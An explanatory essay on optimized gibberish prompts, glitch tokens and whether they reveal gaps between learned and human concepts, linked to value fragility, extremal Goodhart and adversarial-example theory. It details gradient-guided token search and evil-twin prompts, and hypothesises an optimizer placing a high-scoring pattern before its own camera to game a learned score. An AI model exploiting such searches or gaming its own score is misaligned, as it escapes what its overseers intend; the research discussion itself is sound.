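# Do unnatural prompts show that AI concepts differ from human ones?

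## What unnatural prompts are, how they are found, and what they have to do with human values

Unnatural prompts are strings of word fragments that no person would write but that reliably make a language model produce a chosen output. An automatic search can find them. In some of the early searches, researchers wanted better ways of questioning a model than they could think up themselves. The strings have since become evidence in a debate about whether a machine that learns from examples ends up with the same concepts as the people who supplied the examples, and whether it could learn human values that way.

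### Language models, tokens and prompts

*Language Model Inversion* (2023) defines language models as models that output a probability for each possible next token, given the text so far. To write, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and computes again. Training automatically adjusts the model's internal numbers over a very large body of text, so that the tokens that came next in that text get a higher probability.

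Before text reaches the model, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or word pieces from a fixed list. The list has 50,257 entries for GPT-2, which OpenAI published in 2019, and 128,256 for the more recent Llama 3. Common words have their own tokens, and rarer ones are split into several. The list is usually built by merging neighbouring pieces step by step, using rules learned from a sample of text (Land and Bartolo, 2024, *Fishing for Magikarp*). That sample is smaller than the text the model later trains on, and often comes from a different source.

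A prompt is the text that someone gives a model. Some older models, such as BERT and RoBERTa, fill in a blank instead of continuing a passage, so a prompt for them looks like "Obama is a _ by profession". Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, point out that any one prompt gives only a lower bound on what a model has learned, because a different wording, such as "Obama worked as a _", might draw out an answer that the first one misses.

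Inputs that resemble a model's training text are on-distribution and inputs that don't are off-distribution, but the difference is a matter of degree. A film review in ordinary English is on-distribution for BERT, a review full of typos is a little less so, and "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" is far off-distribution.

### Searching for a prompt, token by token

That last string comes from *AutoPrompt*, in which Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) wanted to measure what a model has learned before it is trained for a particular task. One of their tests was sentiment, which meant judging whether a sentence from a film review was favourable. In their handwritten prompt, they put "this movie was" and a blank after the sentence, and compared the probability of "fantastic" with that of "terrible". Their program instead searches for a few tokens to put between the sentence and the blank,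 and must use the same tokens for every review.

The search needs a number to push up. Here it is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, added up over a small set of words that stand for that label:

P(label | prompt) = sum of P(blank = w | prompt) over all words w in the label's set

The program also chooses these words, using a simple classifier on the model's internal state at the blank. This is how both "marvelous" and "philanthrop" came to count as favourable.

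1. Put a placeholder in every slot, take a batch of reviews with known labels, and compute the label probability.
2. For one slot, estimate how much each token in the vocabulary would raise the logarithm of that probability. The model represents every token as a list of numbers, its embedding. Calculus gives the gradient g, the direction in which a small move of the slot's embedding raises the log-probability fastest. Swapping the old token for a new token w then changes the log-probability by roughly (e_w − e_old) · g, where e_w and e_old are the two embeddings. Since e_old is the same for every candidate, it is enough to rank tokens by e_w · g. This costs about as much as running the model once forward and once backward, where testing every token directly would take tens of thousands of runs.
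3. The estimate is good only for small moves, and a change of token is a jump. So the program really tries out the best 10 or 100 candidates, on a different batch of reviews, and keeps whichever prompt scores highest.
4. Repeat for many rounds, checking each round's prompt on reviews outside both batches, and return the best prompt of the whole search.

This kind of procedure is a token search. For RoBERTa, the search selected the string above, so the model receives the review "a real joy." as "a real joy. atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" followed by the blank. With strings found this way, BERT labelled 82.3% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 63.2% with the handwritten prompt. RoBERTa labelled 91.4% correctly, compared with 85.2%. Versions of BERT and RoBERTa with extra training on the task reached 93.5% and 96.7%.

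Those results are for small models from 2020, and the comparison slightly favors the search. Shin and colleagues wrote one English template by intuition before running anything, while the program tuned its prompt on labelled reviews. So the experiment shows that gibberish beat a reasonable first guess, but it doesn't show that every English sentence would have done worse. The search didn't use the test reviews, though, so the string does work on reviews that had no influence on it.

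The same method works for facts. The template is now a subject X, some slots, and a blank Y for the answer, and Shin and colleagues barred proper nouns and common answers from the slots so that a string could not simply contain the solution. Some of what came out for BERT, with the share of test facts where the model's top guess was right:

| Fact | Handwritten prompt | Right | Prompt from token search | Right |
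|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musical genre | X plays Y music | 0.7% | X freaking genre orchestra fiction acid Y | 60.0% |
| Position in a team | X plays in Y position | 0.5% | X played colors skier ↔ defensive Y | 41.7% |
| Place of death | X died in Y | 32.1% | X reorganizationotype photographic studio in Y | 33.5% |
| Country of a capital | X is the capital of Y | 81.1% | X boasts native territory traditionally called Y | 63.3% |

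Over all 41 kinds of fact, the prompts found by the search got up to 43.3% right, compared with 31.1% for the handwritten prompts and 34.1% for the best single prompts of Jiang and colleagues, who mined and paraphrased ordinary text. The large gains come where the English sentence is vague. "Live" completes "X plays _ music" as well as "jazz" does, and a word like "genre" probably makes clear which is meant, whatever the surrounding words. Where plain English makes the question clear, as with capitals, the gibberish prompts can do worse. On two other tasks, spotting paraphrases and judging whether one sentence follows from another, neither kind of prompt did much better than chance in preliminary trials.

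### Prompts optimized for a single word

Early in 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, then at the AI safety training programme SERI-MATS, arrived at a similar method, starting from image recognition. A researcher can start from random input and adjust the pixels until an image classifier's score for "goldfish" is as high as possible. The result has scales and fins, although it isn't a picture of any one goldfish. If it showed only water, that would suggest the classifier had learned to detect the places where goldfish live.

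Rumbelow and Watkins wanted to do the same for text, by finding the input that makes a chosen word as probable as possible as the next token. Because tokens don't vary smoothly as pixels do, they adjusted the embeddings instead. They added terms that keep each embedding close to that of a real token, since most of the space between tokens corresponds to no text. (AutoPrompt avoids this difficulty by only moving from one real token to another.) They applied this method, which they called prompt generation, to GPT-2 and compared the optimized strings with sensible prompts they had written for the same target words. They reported that it reliably finds a string that produces the target. They also ran the search for one target many times from different random starts and counted which tokens recurred, which gives a rough picture of what the model associates with the word. They recommended the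 method for drawing out a model's knowledge and for generating adversarial inputs, which are inputs built by a search to make a model go wrong.

In the comments under Rumbelow and Watkins's post, a reader described trying the idea on a paragraph of health advice about COVID, letting the program change only a few tokens. One result includes the words "infected Majesty the virus will experience mild to moderate 74 illness". After that paragraph, GPT-2 gave " 74" a probability of more than 99.5% of coming next. This is very likely due largely to the 74 already in the text, since language models readily repeat recent text. The reader found the task much harder with a penalty on repetition.

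Later searches targeted whole answers. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2024), in *Prompts have evil twins*, looked for unreadable strings that could replace ordinary prompts. They had a model write 100 documents in response to an ordinary prompt, then searched for the token string that made those documents most probable. These strings reproduced the effect of the original prompts more closely than prompts GPT-4 wrote from the same documents, and they also worked on other models. Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, used a similar search for forensics, to recover the exact input that produced a given output.

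### Glitch tokens are a different thing

Rumbelow and Watkins's project became famous for finding odd tokens, which are easy to confuse with unnatural prompts. They kept coming across tokens such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint" while grouping tokens by how close their embeddings are. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". A GPT-3 model asked to repeat "StreamerBot" replied "You're a jerk." They then tried all 50,257 tokens and found that 374 gave trouble, of which they classed about 133 as truly weird. The others were mostly fragments like "ignty", which ChatGPT turned into "sovereignty".

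They guessed that this happened because the tokenizer and the model were trained on different text. The token list came from scraped web pages, which included usernames, game logs and back-end text from online shops, while the model's training text was more heavily filtered. If a token rarely occurs in training, its embedding barely changes and the model gets little practice using it.

The guess has held up well. Land and Bartolo found that " SolidGoldMagikarp" fails in both GPT-J and Phi-2, which use GPT-2's token list but learned from other text. It was not among the confirmed failures in GPT-2 itself. GPT-NeoX's tokenizer was built from the same dataset the model was trained on, and only 10 of its 993 suspect tokens failed their test, compared with 200 of 999 in GPT-J. For OLMo, whose training data is public, they could check directly, and the warning signs in the embeddings correlated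 with how often each token had occurred in training. Across models, the affected tokens typically make up between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. *glitch token catalog almost a full clear*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counted tokens in 20,610 files of OpenWebText, a public collection of web text, and found that most of the known glitch tokens were rare there ("@#&", for instance, appears in 25 files).

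Meaninglessness alone does not explain why GPT-J fails to copy most glitch tokens. In a follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins showed the model three examples of a string and its exact copy, then gave it a new string to copy. It copied all 100 English words and all 100 meaningless strings of letters and digits, but only 17 of 85 glitch tokens.

Recent models still have glitch tokens. Willison (2025) links to a survey of them in the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and R1, where " Nameeee" came back as emoji or a mathematical expression, and *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes to repair them in finished models by splitting the affected text into different tokens. But glitch tokens are a poor guide to unnatural prompts. A glitch token causes errors by itself because it was very rare in the model's training data, whereas "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" is a new combination of mostly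 everyday words, and it improves RoBERTa's performance.

### The link to human values

The link to human values comes from an older essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009). Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that human value has many parts and that a future controlled by a powerful mind that shares almost all of them could still be worth nearly nothing. His main example is boredom. A mind with practically all of human morality except the dislike of repetition might work out the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. He claims that more than one such omission, though not necessarily every one, would make the future nearly worthless. The essay mostly states this conclusion and refers readers to his earlier posts for the argument. The general claim, called value fragility, is that a world strongly optimized for values slightly different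 from ours would contain little that we value.

Yudkowsky wrote about parts missing from a mind's values before anyone had found an unnatural prompt. Some people now see these prompts as a small example of the same danger, in which a learned concept agrees with the human one on familiar inputs but differs from it on inputs found by a hard search. Does a gibberish string that works show that the model has the concept wrong, or is it only an input that nobody will ever send?

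## The view that unnatural prompts reveal a gap between learned and human concepts

People who see a fault in the model when a gibberish string works start from a claim about what a concept is. A concept divides possible inputs into cases and everything else. The full set of its cases, including inputs that nobody has ever produced, is its extension. The argument compares the extension of a concept in the model, such as "favourable review" in RoBERTa, with the extension of the same concept in people:

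1. Two concepts are the same only if they have the same extension.
2. A search can find strings that are in the extension of the model's concept and outside the extension of the human one.
3. So the model's concept isn't the human one, even if the two agree on every text that anyone has ever written.

Experiments can test only the premise about what a search can find. The premise about extensions is philosophical, and the conclusion follows from the two together. Ordinary testing can't refute the argument, because a test set of film reviews contains only film reviews. A model could label all of them correctly even if the extension of its concept included many things that no person would call a review.

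### What optimized inputs might show

Rumbelow and Watkins first made this kind of claim about images. They pointed out that the optimized goldfish image is unlike anything in the training data of VGG, an image classifier, and concluded, "We're seeing what VGG has learned." They then applied the idea to language models, where their search also doesn't aim for realistic inputs. They jokingly invited readers to lament the state of the internet that had led to the strings it found for the word " girl". The joke makes sense only if the strings reflect what the model learned from its training text.

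Google Research's *Inceptionism* uses such images to check what a network has learned. Developers train a network on many examples, hoping it extracts the essence of a fork (a handle and two to four tines) and learns to ignore size, colour and orientation. Good results on photographs don't confirm this, since the network might recognise forks by the plates next to them. Developers can check by making an image of what the network responds to as a fork.

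The scales and fins in a typical image of this kind come partly from the classifier and partly from the researchers' own requirements, though. If researchers raise only the classifier's score, they usually get noise and fine repetitive patterns that the network responds to strongly but people find meaningless. To get something recognisable, they normally add terms that favour smooth, natural-looking pictures. The classifier labels both the noise and the recognisable picture "goldfish", so it would be misleading to treat either one as representative of all the images it gives that label.

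Critics also object that optimized images cause internal activity that natural images never cause, and so reveal little about how a network normally works. In *Prototype Generation*, Tagade and Rumbelow (2023) answer with a stricter method for image classifiers. They compared the network's internal activations for their generated images and for natural ones, and report that the two were similar. They also report that the generated images revealed spurious correlations that accuracy tests miss. These results are good evidence that optimized inputs can show what a network has learned, but weaker evidence of a gap between learned and human concepts, because a method that aims for natural internal activity will tend to leave out the strangest inputs.

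Nobody has established the same for the text prompts. *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature* places Rumbelow and Watkins's method closer to adversarial examples than to visualizing what a network has learned. *Intriguing properties of language models* describes an internal signature of optimized prompts that developers might use to detect them before the model finishes its answer. This signature suggests that the model doesn't process these prompts quite like ordinary text.

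Glitch tokens have also persuaded some people of this view. Rumbelow and Watkins found that a GPT-3 model asked to repeat " guiActiveUn" replied "You are a banana" about half the time. A chatbot can easily seem human-like in normal use, but a person who meets an unfamiliar symbol doesn't respond this way. The comparison isn't quite fair, since a person can break a symbol down into lines and dots, while a token has no smaller parts for the model to examine. The model also probably met these tokens very rarely in training, so the replies show how it handles an input about which it learned almost nothing, not that it learned a concept wrongly. The case does show how badly people predict a model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, since nobody seems to have predicted these replies, though the explanation looks obvious now.

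### Davis's squiggly set

Davis (2024) states the worry most clearly in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, which discusses adversarial images. An attacker can use the calculation that normally improves a classifier during training to find a change to an image's pixels that makes an error more likely. That change can be too small for people to notice, yet the classifier assigns a nonsense label with extreme confidence.

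Davis then asks why it should matter that a classifier fails on images built to fool it. One practical reason is that many real programs have to deal with hostile users, but his own concern would remain even without attackers. Developers believe they have trained a program to recognise birds, but it may have learned "a squiggly alien set in imagespace" that includes many obvious non-birds and excludes many obvious birds. Adversarial examples would then be evidence of what the program had learned all along, even if it had labelled every bird correctly until then.

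He also considers whether the squiggles are just random quirks. Training stops at the first solution that works, and that solution could behave arbitrarily on any input it never trained on, like a hastily written program that passes its tests. But an adversarial image built to fool one classifier often fools others too, and often gets the same wrong label from them, which would be unlikely if each classifier had its own random quirks. The "evil twin" prompts of Melamed, McCabe and colleagues raise the same doubt for text, since they worked on models other than the one used to find them. One explanation is that classifiers rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the right answer but that people don't notice. If so, the learned set differs from the human one, but not at random.

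Davis doesn't regard the problem as permanent. On the evidence he reviews, he thinks that better training methods may remove most of the squiggles.

### Is a concept the set of its cases?

The argument requires only that concepts covering different cases be different concepts. A common objection to defining concepts by extension is that two concepts can cover the same cases and still differ, but this does not affect the argument. For example, if every animal with a heart also has kidneys, "animal with a heart" and "animal with kidneys" pick out the same animals but are different concepts.

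A concept's extension can't be everything that sets off its label, because some things set it off by mistake. Someone walking past a shop at dusk might see a mannequin and think it's a person. We can tell she made a mistake because she would correct herself after a closer look. Philosophers call the difficulty of separating true cases from mistakes the disjunction problem, because without a way to do it, her concept would have to be "person or mannequin at dusk". So anyone who claims that a string falls under a model's concept has to show that the model isn't making a mistake by its own standard, as well as that the string makes it output "goldfish" or "favourable".

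A defender of the argument can reply that RoBERTa can't take a second look, because it computes the same output whenever it gets the same string. On this view, the model has no standard of its own beyond its responses, and they are all there is to its concept. But people can ask a model about the same string in different ways and compare its responses. If a model gives a string a high score as a favourable review but answers "no" when asked whether the string is a review at all, the high score looks more like the woman's mistake at dusk. Shin and colleagues measured only which word the model put in the blank, so their results can't distinguish a wrong concept from a mistake.

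Alternatively, we could identify a concept by the part it plays in ordinary judgment. Concepts might be like clusters of points, which have a definite centre and spread even if nobody can say whether some point near the edge belongs. People share the concept of a rose even if they disagree about an odd hybrid, so two learners could have the same concept without having exactly the same extension. This seems right about borderline cases, but gibberish inputs aren't borderline cases. A noisy image that a classifier labels "goldfish" with near certainty is far outside what people mean by a goldfish, so anyone who takes this view has to allow for confident errors far from the centre.

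The cluster picture fits the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that the structure of the world favours certain concepts, so different learners tend to arrive at the same ones. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* describes two versions, a distinction proposed by John Maxwell. In the "unique" version, people and machines converge on one definitive set of concepts. In the "useful" version, there are few enough good concepts that a capable machine has a good chance of finding the ones people use. Unnatural prompts count against the unique version if it covers every possible input. They are much weaker evidence against the useful version, which doesn't require people and machines to draw the same boundaries everywhere.

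A researcher who cares about the role a concept plays would also run different tests. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) draw a comparison with the history of astronomy, in which Kepler's predictions of planetary motion later led to Newtonian mechanics. A model might predict orbits well without having found anything like Newton's laws. To test a trained model, they choose a postulated model of the world, generate small artificial datasets from it, let the trained model adapt to them, and check whether it extrapolates as the postulated model would. This tests how a model extends what it knows to new problems, while a token search tests how it responds to one extreme input. A model could do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

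Which definition is better probably depends on what people want to do with the concept. For sorting film reviews, its role in ordinary judgment is what matters, and some mislabelled gibberish does no harm. If a program searches all possible inputs for the one that best fits the concept, the whole extension matters, because the search can end up anywhere in it.

### What the strings are cases of

The argument needs strings that the model counts and people don't, and the experiments vary a lot in how well they provide them.

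Adversarial images provide the best examples of a classifier's answer differing from a clear human one. People agree that a picture shows a bird, for instance, but the classifier labels it something else.

"atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" is a different sort of case. The string comes after a real review and helps RoBERTa label that review correctly, but RoBERTa doesn't classify the string itself as a favourable review. If the string falls under any concept, it's "a request for the sentiment of the preceding sentence", and people wouldn't recognise it as one. So the experiment does show a strange extension for that concept, but it also shows RoBERTa's labels matching people's more often on which reviews are favourable. Shin and colleagues' search rewarded correct answers, so a string that looks absurd to people can still lead to results they would accept.

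Rumbelow and Watkins's strings, which make a chosen next word very probable, are even harder to interpret. Nobody writes such gibberish, so people have no firm view about which word comes next. A model that gives one word a very high probability there is surely overconfident, but its prediction doesn't conflict with any human answer. GPT-2's concept of a girl might match ours perfectly even if it predicts " girl" after nonsense, because predicting a word is a different task from judging that the word applies to something. Similarly, a person can automatically say "Rudolph" after hearing "red-nosed" without believing that a reindeer is present.

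A false positive for the concept "good" would be a judgment that some outcome is good when people who understood it would say it isn't. Making a model output the word " good" doesn't show that it has made such a judgment. The closest evidence would come from models trained to score answers or outcomes, because their high scores do express judgments. Strings that make a model output a single word only show that a function learned from text can take extreme values where the text gave it no guidance. This is true of learned functions in general, so it makes errors in a learned score more plausible, but it doesn't show how large they are.

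The argument also assumes that the human concept, like the learned one, has an extension that covers inputs nobody has seen. This is nearly true for trees and birds, since people would mostly agree about a new photograph. But people already disagree about what is good in familiar situations, and they have no settled view about most strange futures. Defenders of the argument therefore usually compare the machine's values with what people would want after careful reflection. Nobody can observe that, so no experiment can compare the two extensions directly.

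### From strings to human values

The argument extends from strings to human values only if two more claims are true. A machine would have to learn what people want in roughly the way a classifier learns what a bird is, and a strong optimizer would have to find the outcomes where the learned version is wrong.

Whether values can be learned in this way is disputed. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts* (2024) raises the possibility that an advanced AI's concepts would be incommensurable with ours, and points out that nobody understands how agents come to represent the world. By contrast, *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* reports that John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, gives a probability of about 70% that neural networks and similar systems trained to predict will develop a simple internal representation of human values. The reasoning is that "human" is a natural concept and that information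 about human values comes with it. This is his personal estimate and is not based on an experiment.

A concept of a tree helps with almost any prediction about a forest, whereas a program that tracked every particle could predict the world without any concept of value. Language models, however, learn from text in which people constantly explain what they want and complain about what they got, and a model can't predict such text well without some grasp of human preferences. But the text mostly concerns familiar choices, and the argument is about unfamiliar ones.

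Davis grants that modern training has weakened the original form of the worry, Yudkowsky's mind without boredom. Language models put English adjectives in the conventional order, with opinion before size and size before age, although no programmer gave them the rule. Image generators don't leave the nostrils off faces, an example Davis takes from Katja Grace. Leaving out one important part now seems a less likely mistake. Davis still sees danger in using a learned judgment that is nearly always right on natural inputs to drive an enormous search through unnatural ones.

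The general principle is value fragility, which applies to any two value systems that differ slightly, so it might also hold between two people. It depends on intense optimization, so an assistant with a slightly wrong idea of honesty would probably behave almost exactly like an honest one when helping with a tax return.

The principle has exceptions. Someone who only wants at least one paperclip to exist will be perfectly happy with a world where another agent has made as many as possible. And if an agent cares somewhat about how things go by other people's standards, it will use some of its power on their behalf, which may be enough for people with modest wants.

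### Why a harder search finds more errors

The usual argument for value fragility is called extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. A slightly wrong measure of value may track real value closely among the options that people normally consider. A very intensive search considers far more options, most of them unlike the normal ones, and the measure may not track real value among those. An outcome with the highest possible score could then be worth no more, on average, than one picked at random, and most random arrangements of matter contain nothing that people care about.

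A small example shows the effect of optimization pressure. Suppose there are a million possible outcomes, each with a true value between 0 and 1, and a learned score that is exactly right for all but one of them. That one has a true value of 0 but a learned score of 2. A program that draws 100 outcomes at random and picks the one with the highest score will pick the bad outcome about once in 10,000 attempts. A program that searches all million will pick it every time. Both programs use the same score, so the difference comes only from how many outcomes they search.

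Some algebra shows which property of the score matters. Write V(x) for the true value of an outcome x, L(x) for its learned score, and e(x) = L(x) − V(x) for the error. Let h be the outcome with the highest true value and m the outcome with the highest learned score. Since L(m) is at least as large as L(h), it follows that

V(h) − V(m) ≤ e(m) − e(h)

The left side is what people lose when the optimizer picks m instead of h. If the error on every outcome is at most some small number ε in either direction, people lose at most 2ε, however hard the optimizer searches. If the error is only known to be small on familiar outcomes, e(m) could be anything, so the inequality puts no limit on the loss.

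It matters a great deal whether learned functions have small errors everywhere or only on familiar inputs. Adversarial images show that ordinary image classifiers don't have small errors everywhere. A small loss is therefore not guaranteed, but the loss won't necessarily be large, because the outcome with the highest score might still be a good one.

*Formalizing the fragility of values* takes a middle position of this kind. Putting a minus sign in front of a correct description of human values is about the smallest possible change to it, and an optimizer would then produce the worst possible outcome. But small changes usually have small effects. If value falls away smoothly around a single best point, an error that moves the point slightly leads an optimizer to a slightly worse outcome. For example, someone who likes a room at 20 degrees will hardly mind if the thermostat is set to 20.5.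 *Formalizing the fragility of values* states the belief that, under plausible amounts of optimization, a substantial fraction of the approximate value systems an AI might really acquire would lead to catastrophe and a substantial fraction would turn out well, though nobody has measured these fractions.

In one respect, unnatural prompts give better evidence about extremal Goodhart than adversarial images do. Someone who builds an adversarial image starts with a picture that people can identify and looks for a small change that makes the classifier wrong. A powerful optimizer would look only for a high score, so it would run into errors only if they were common among the highest-scoring inputs. Rumbelow and Watkins's search also doesn't select for inputs that people would find wrong, yet it produced nonsense.

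However, the nonsense prompts still contain relevant words. The string that made BERT best at naming musical genres includes "genre" and "orchestra", and the one for positions in a team includes "played" and "defensive". Strong searches for these relations thus kept much of what people associate with them. This is evidence against the most pessimistic version of extremal Goodhart, in which the measure carries no information at its extremes. But a powerful AI could run a far larger search, and the link to human associations might weaken as the search gets harder.

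### Slightly different by whose measure?

Value fragility is about values that differ slightly, but what counts as a slight difference depends on how someone measures it. Two descriptions of a good life might seem nearly identical to people but be far apart in a network's internal representation, or the other way round. The misplaced minus sign is a tiny edit that enormously changes a program's meaning. If nobody knows how to measure the distance between values as people judge it, then it is unclear what training a machine to be "close" to human values means, because the machine may be close only by its own measure.

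GPT-2's embeddings show that a learned measure of distance can be sensible in some ways and odd in others. Rumbelow and Watkins found the glitch tokens while grouping these embeddings. Related words tended to fall in the same group, and many groups were much the same from different random starts. They then looked for the token nearest the centre of each group, expecting it to sum up the group's meaning. It was often a glitch token, and it rarely belonged to the group.

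An optimist can answer that machine learning is good at finding the right measures of similarity. No one could write a simple formula for which photographs resemble each other, but trained classifiers recognise objects very well. With richer data, such as sound and touch, and a chance to act on the world and see what happens, they might come to group things much as people do. Defenders of the view can reply that a classifier can predict well without judging similarity as people do. A classifier with excellent test results can represent two images that look identical to people as very different. Even if a later system shared our sense of similarity, people would need a way to check this before relying on it.

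A commenter on Davis's post explains why this difficulty might block the standard remedy, adversarial training. This method improves a classifier by training it on altered images, usually on the assumption that any image within a set distance of a labelled one deserves the same label. There's no such distance for whole outcomes, because nobody can assume that an outcome is still equally good after a small physical change. Developers could ask people to judge each new outcome instead, but this would be slow and expensive, and people's judgments may have adversarial examples of their own.

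### From a string to a state of the world

A token search can also change a string more freely than any optimizer can arrange the world, because the search can put any token on its list in every position.

Suppose a program draws up plans, predicts the outcome of each one in words, and scores the prediction with a learned concept of a good outcome. If it can write any description at all, a hard search may well find gibberish with a very high score. Nobody could act on that description, so the program would probably be useless. If the program can only score accurate descriptions of what its plans would do, the search is much more limited, and a false positive on gibberish matters only if an accurate description of some real plan's outcome triggers the same error. Finding a gibberish string that scores well doesn't show that such a plan exists.

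The limits are less reassuring than they may seem, because plans can also affect the descriptions. If the program scores the world through cameras, it could put a high-scoring pattern in front of a lens, making an unnatural input part of the world. A strong optimizer would also consider many possible futures that no person has thought of. Some of them might be as far from the data the concept was learned from as gibberish is from RoBERTa's training data, even though an honest description of them would contain only ordinary words.

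None of the searches for unnatural prompts tests this, because they all look for text. A more direct test would be to train a scoring model on human judgments of outcomes, search through outcomes that a plan could bring about, and ask people whether the highest-scoring ones are any good.

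## The reply that any function of so many inputs has such points

A common reply to the argument is that there are so many possible inputs that a search would find some that even a nearly perfect model misjudges. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are 50,257^10, or about 10^47, strings of ten tokens. If a model judged all but one in a trillion (10^12) of these strings exactly as people would, it would still misjudge about 10^35 of them. On this view, finding one such string is almost no evidence about whether the model has learned the concept.

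### What a successful search is evidence for

The reply is a claim about evidence, so it helps to put it in terms of probabilities. Call a learned concept faithful if it matches the human one on all but a tiny share of strings, and unfaithful if it matches on familiar text but goes wrong on much of the rest. When someone sees a search succeed, her odds that the concept is unfaithful should change as follows:

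new odds = old odds × P(success | unfaithful) / P(success | faithful)

If searches for adversarial inputs succeed 99.9% of the time on unfaithful concepts and 99% of the time on faithful ones, the likelihood ratio is about 1.01, and a successful search should move someone from 50% to 50.2% confidence that a concept is unfaithful. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) shows that such inputs exist even for image networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

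The strictest form of the argument from extensions survives this reply, because a single misjudged string shows that two extensions differ. But two people would also disagree about some of 10^47 strings, so by that standard nobody shares a concept with anyone else. To say something interesting, defenders of the argument need to show that the errors are common, systematic or easy to find. Some observations bear on whether they are.

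Counting the possible inputs shows only that bad strings exist, not how much effort it takes to find them. A search that runs for 1,000 rounds and tries 100 candidates in each tests 100,000 strings. If one in every trillion strings were bad and these were scattered at random, the search would have about a one in ten million chance of finding one. So when a search this short nearly always succeeds, either bad strings are much more common than that or the model's gradient leads the search to them. The result is still hard to interpret without a comparison, such as how long the same search takes on another model.

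Transfer between models is better evidence. If two models each misjudged one string in a trillion and their errors were independent, a string that fooled one would have about a one-in-a-trillion chance of fooling the other. Even a 1% transfer rate would be overwhelming evidence that the errors have a common source, and the "evil twin" prompts did work on other models.

It also matters whether the strings are related to the target. BERT's string for musical genres included related words, which we wouldn't expect if the errors were random. So one set of strings can be evidence both that a model's errors are systematic and that its concept is partly right.

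### Why errors can lie close to ordinary inputs

Counting shows that errors exist, but to show where they are, theorists use concentration of measure, the tendency of high-dimensional spaces to have nearly all their volume close to any large region. Many places on a globe are far from the equator, but on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, a random point is typically only about 1/√n from the equator, which is 0.045 when n is 500. A short step therefore takes almost any point in one hemisphere into the other. Any other region that covers half of the sphere is at least as easy to reach from the rest as a hemisphere is.

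Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, applied this to classifiers. They treat an image as a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, which makes it a point in an n-dimensional cube. Their theorem needs these assumptions:

- The classifier gives every point in the cube a label.
- The class in question, c, gets at most half of the cube.
- The images of class c come from a distribution whose density never exceeds some number U_c. If all points in the cube are equally likely, U_c is 1. The more the images crowd into a small part of the cube, the larger it is.

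Then a random image of class c has at least the probability

1 − U_c · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

of being misclassified already or of lying within distance ε of a point with a different label. (Distance here is the ordinary straight-line kind.) The design of the classifier doesn't matter at all.

With U_c = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is 99.97%. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers, and two random points in the unit cube with that many dimensions are about 22.6 apart. A step of length 1 changes each number by about 0.018 on average.

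Photographs don't fill the cube evenly, though. Suppose the images of one class were spread evenly over a region where each number covers only half its range. U_c would then be 2^3072, or about 10^925, and the formula would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 18, most of the distance between two random points. Real photographs are more concentrated than this, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. The theorem also doesn't cover a classifier that can answer "don't know". Under the theorem, nearby points with another label count even if people would label them differently too.

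Shafahi and colleagues themselves conclude that the complexity of the images does more than the number of dimensions to make classifiers easy to fool. They enlarged MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that this adds dimensions without making the digits fundamentally easier to attack, since an attacker needs a change twice as large in an image twice as wide. They also compared digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10, a set of photographs with almost the same number of dimensions. Classifiers for the photographs were far easier to fool.

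### A network that made no errors in 20 million tests

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (first titled *Adversarial Spheres*), studied a problem simple enough to check exactly. A network has to tell which of two spheres a point is on. The spheres have the same centre in 500 dimensions, and their radii are 1 and 1.3. An ordinary network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere. A search along the surface of a sphere still found errors, and on the inner sphere the nearest one was on average 0.18 away from a random point. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. When they trained the same network in fewer than 100 dimensions, their search found no errors.

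They then trained a simpler network whose boundary between the classes is always an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere:

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1

Here z is the input after a rotation. The network classifies every point correctly if each α is between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 10 million test points from each sphere, but 325 of the 500 α values were outside this range. A random point has a little of its length in every direction, so the α values that are too high and too low cancel out. A search for errors finds points with most of their length along a direction whose α is outside the range. When trained on an unlimited supply of new points, the same network learned α values that were all within the range.

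This result supports the counting reply, because a network with an estimated error rate of about 10^−20 still had errors that a search could find. But defenders of the argument can use it too, because the network had learned the wrong shape. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that a person wouldn't need a million examples to notice that every point is at a distance of exactly 1 or 1.3 from the centre. The network got perfect test results even though its rule differed from the true one, and defenders say the same thing happens with birds and values.

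Gilmer and colleagues also proved that errors must be close for any model of this data. If a model classifies a share p of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most roughly Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For a model that gets 99% right in 500 dimensions, the limit is about 0.10. The networks they trained were close to this limit, so their errors were about as far away as possible given how many there were.

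*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) makes a similar argument for photographs with random noise added. If a classifier gets some noisy copies of a photograph wrong, there must be an error fairly close to the photograph. In one of the paper's comparisons, a flat boundary between the classes would put the nearest error at a distance of 0.081, and a search found an error at 0.159. In another, the distances were 0.246 and 0.189.

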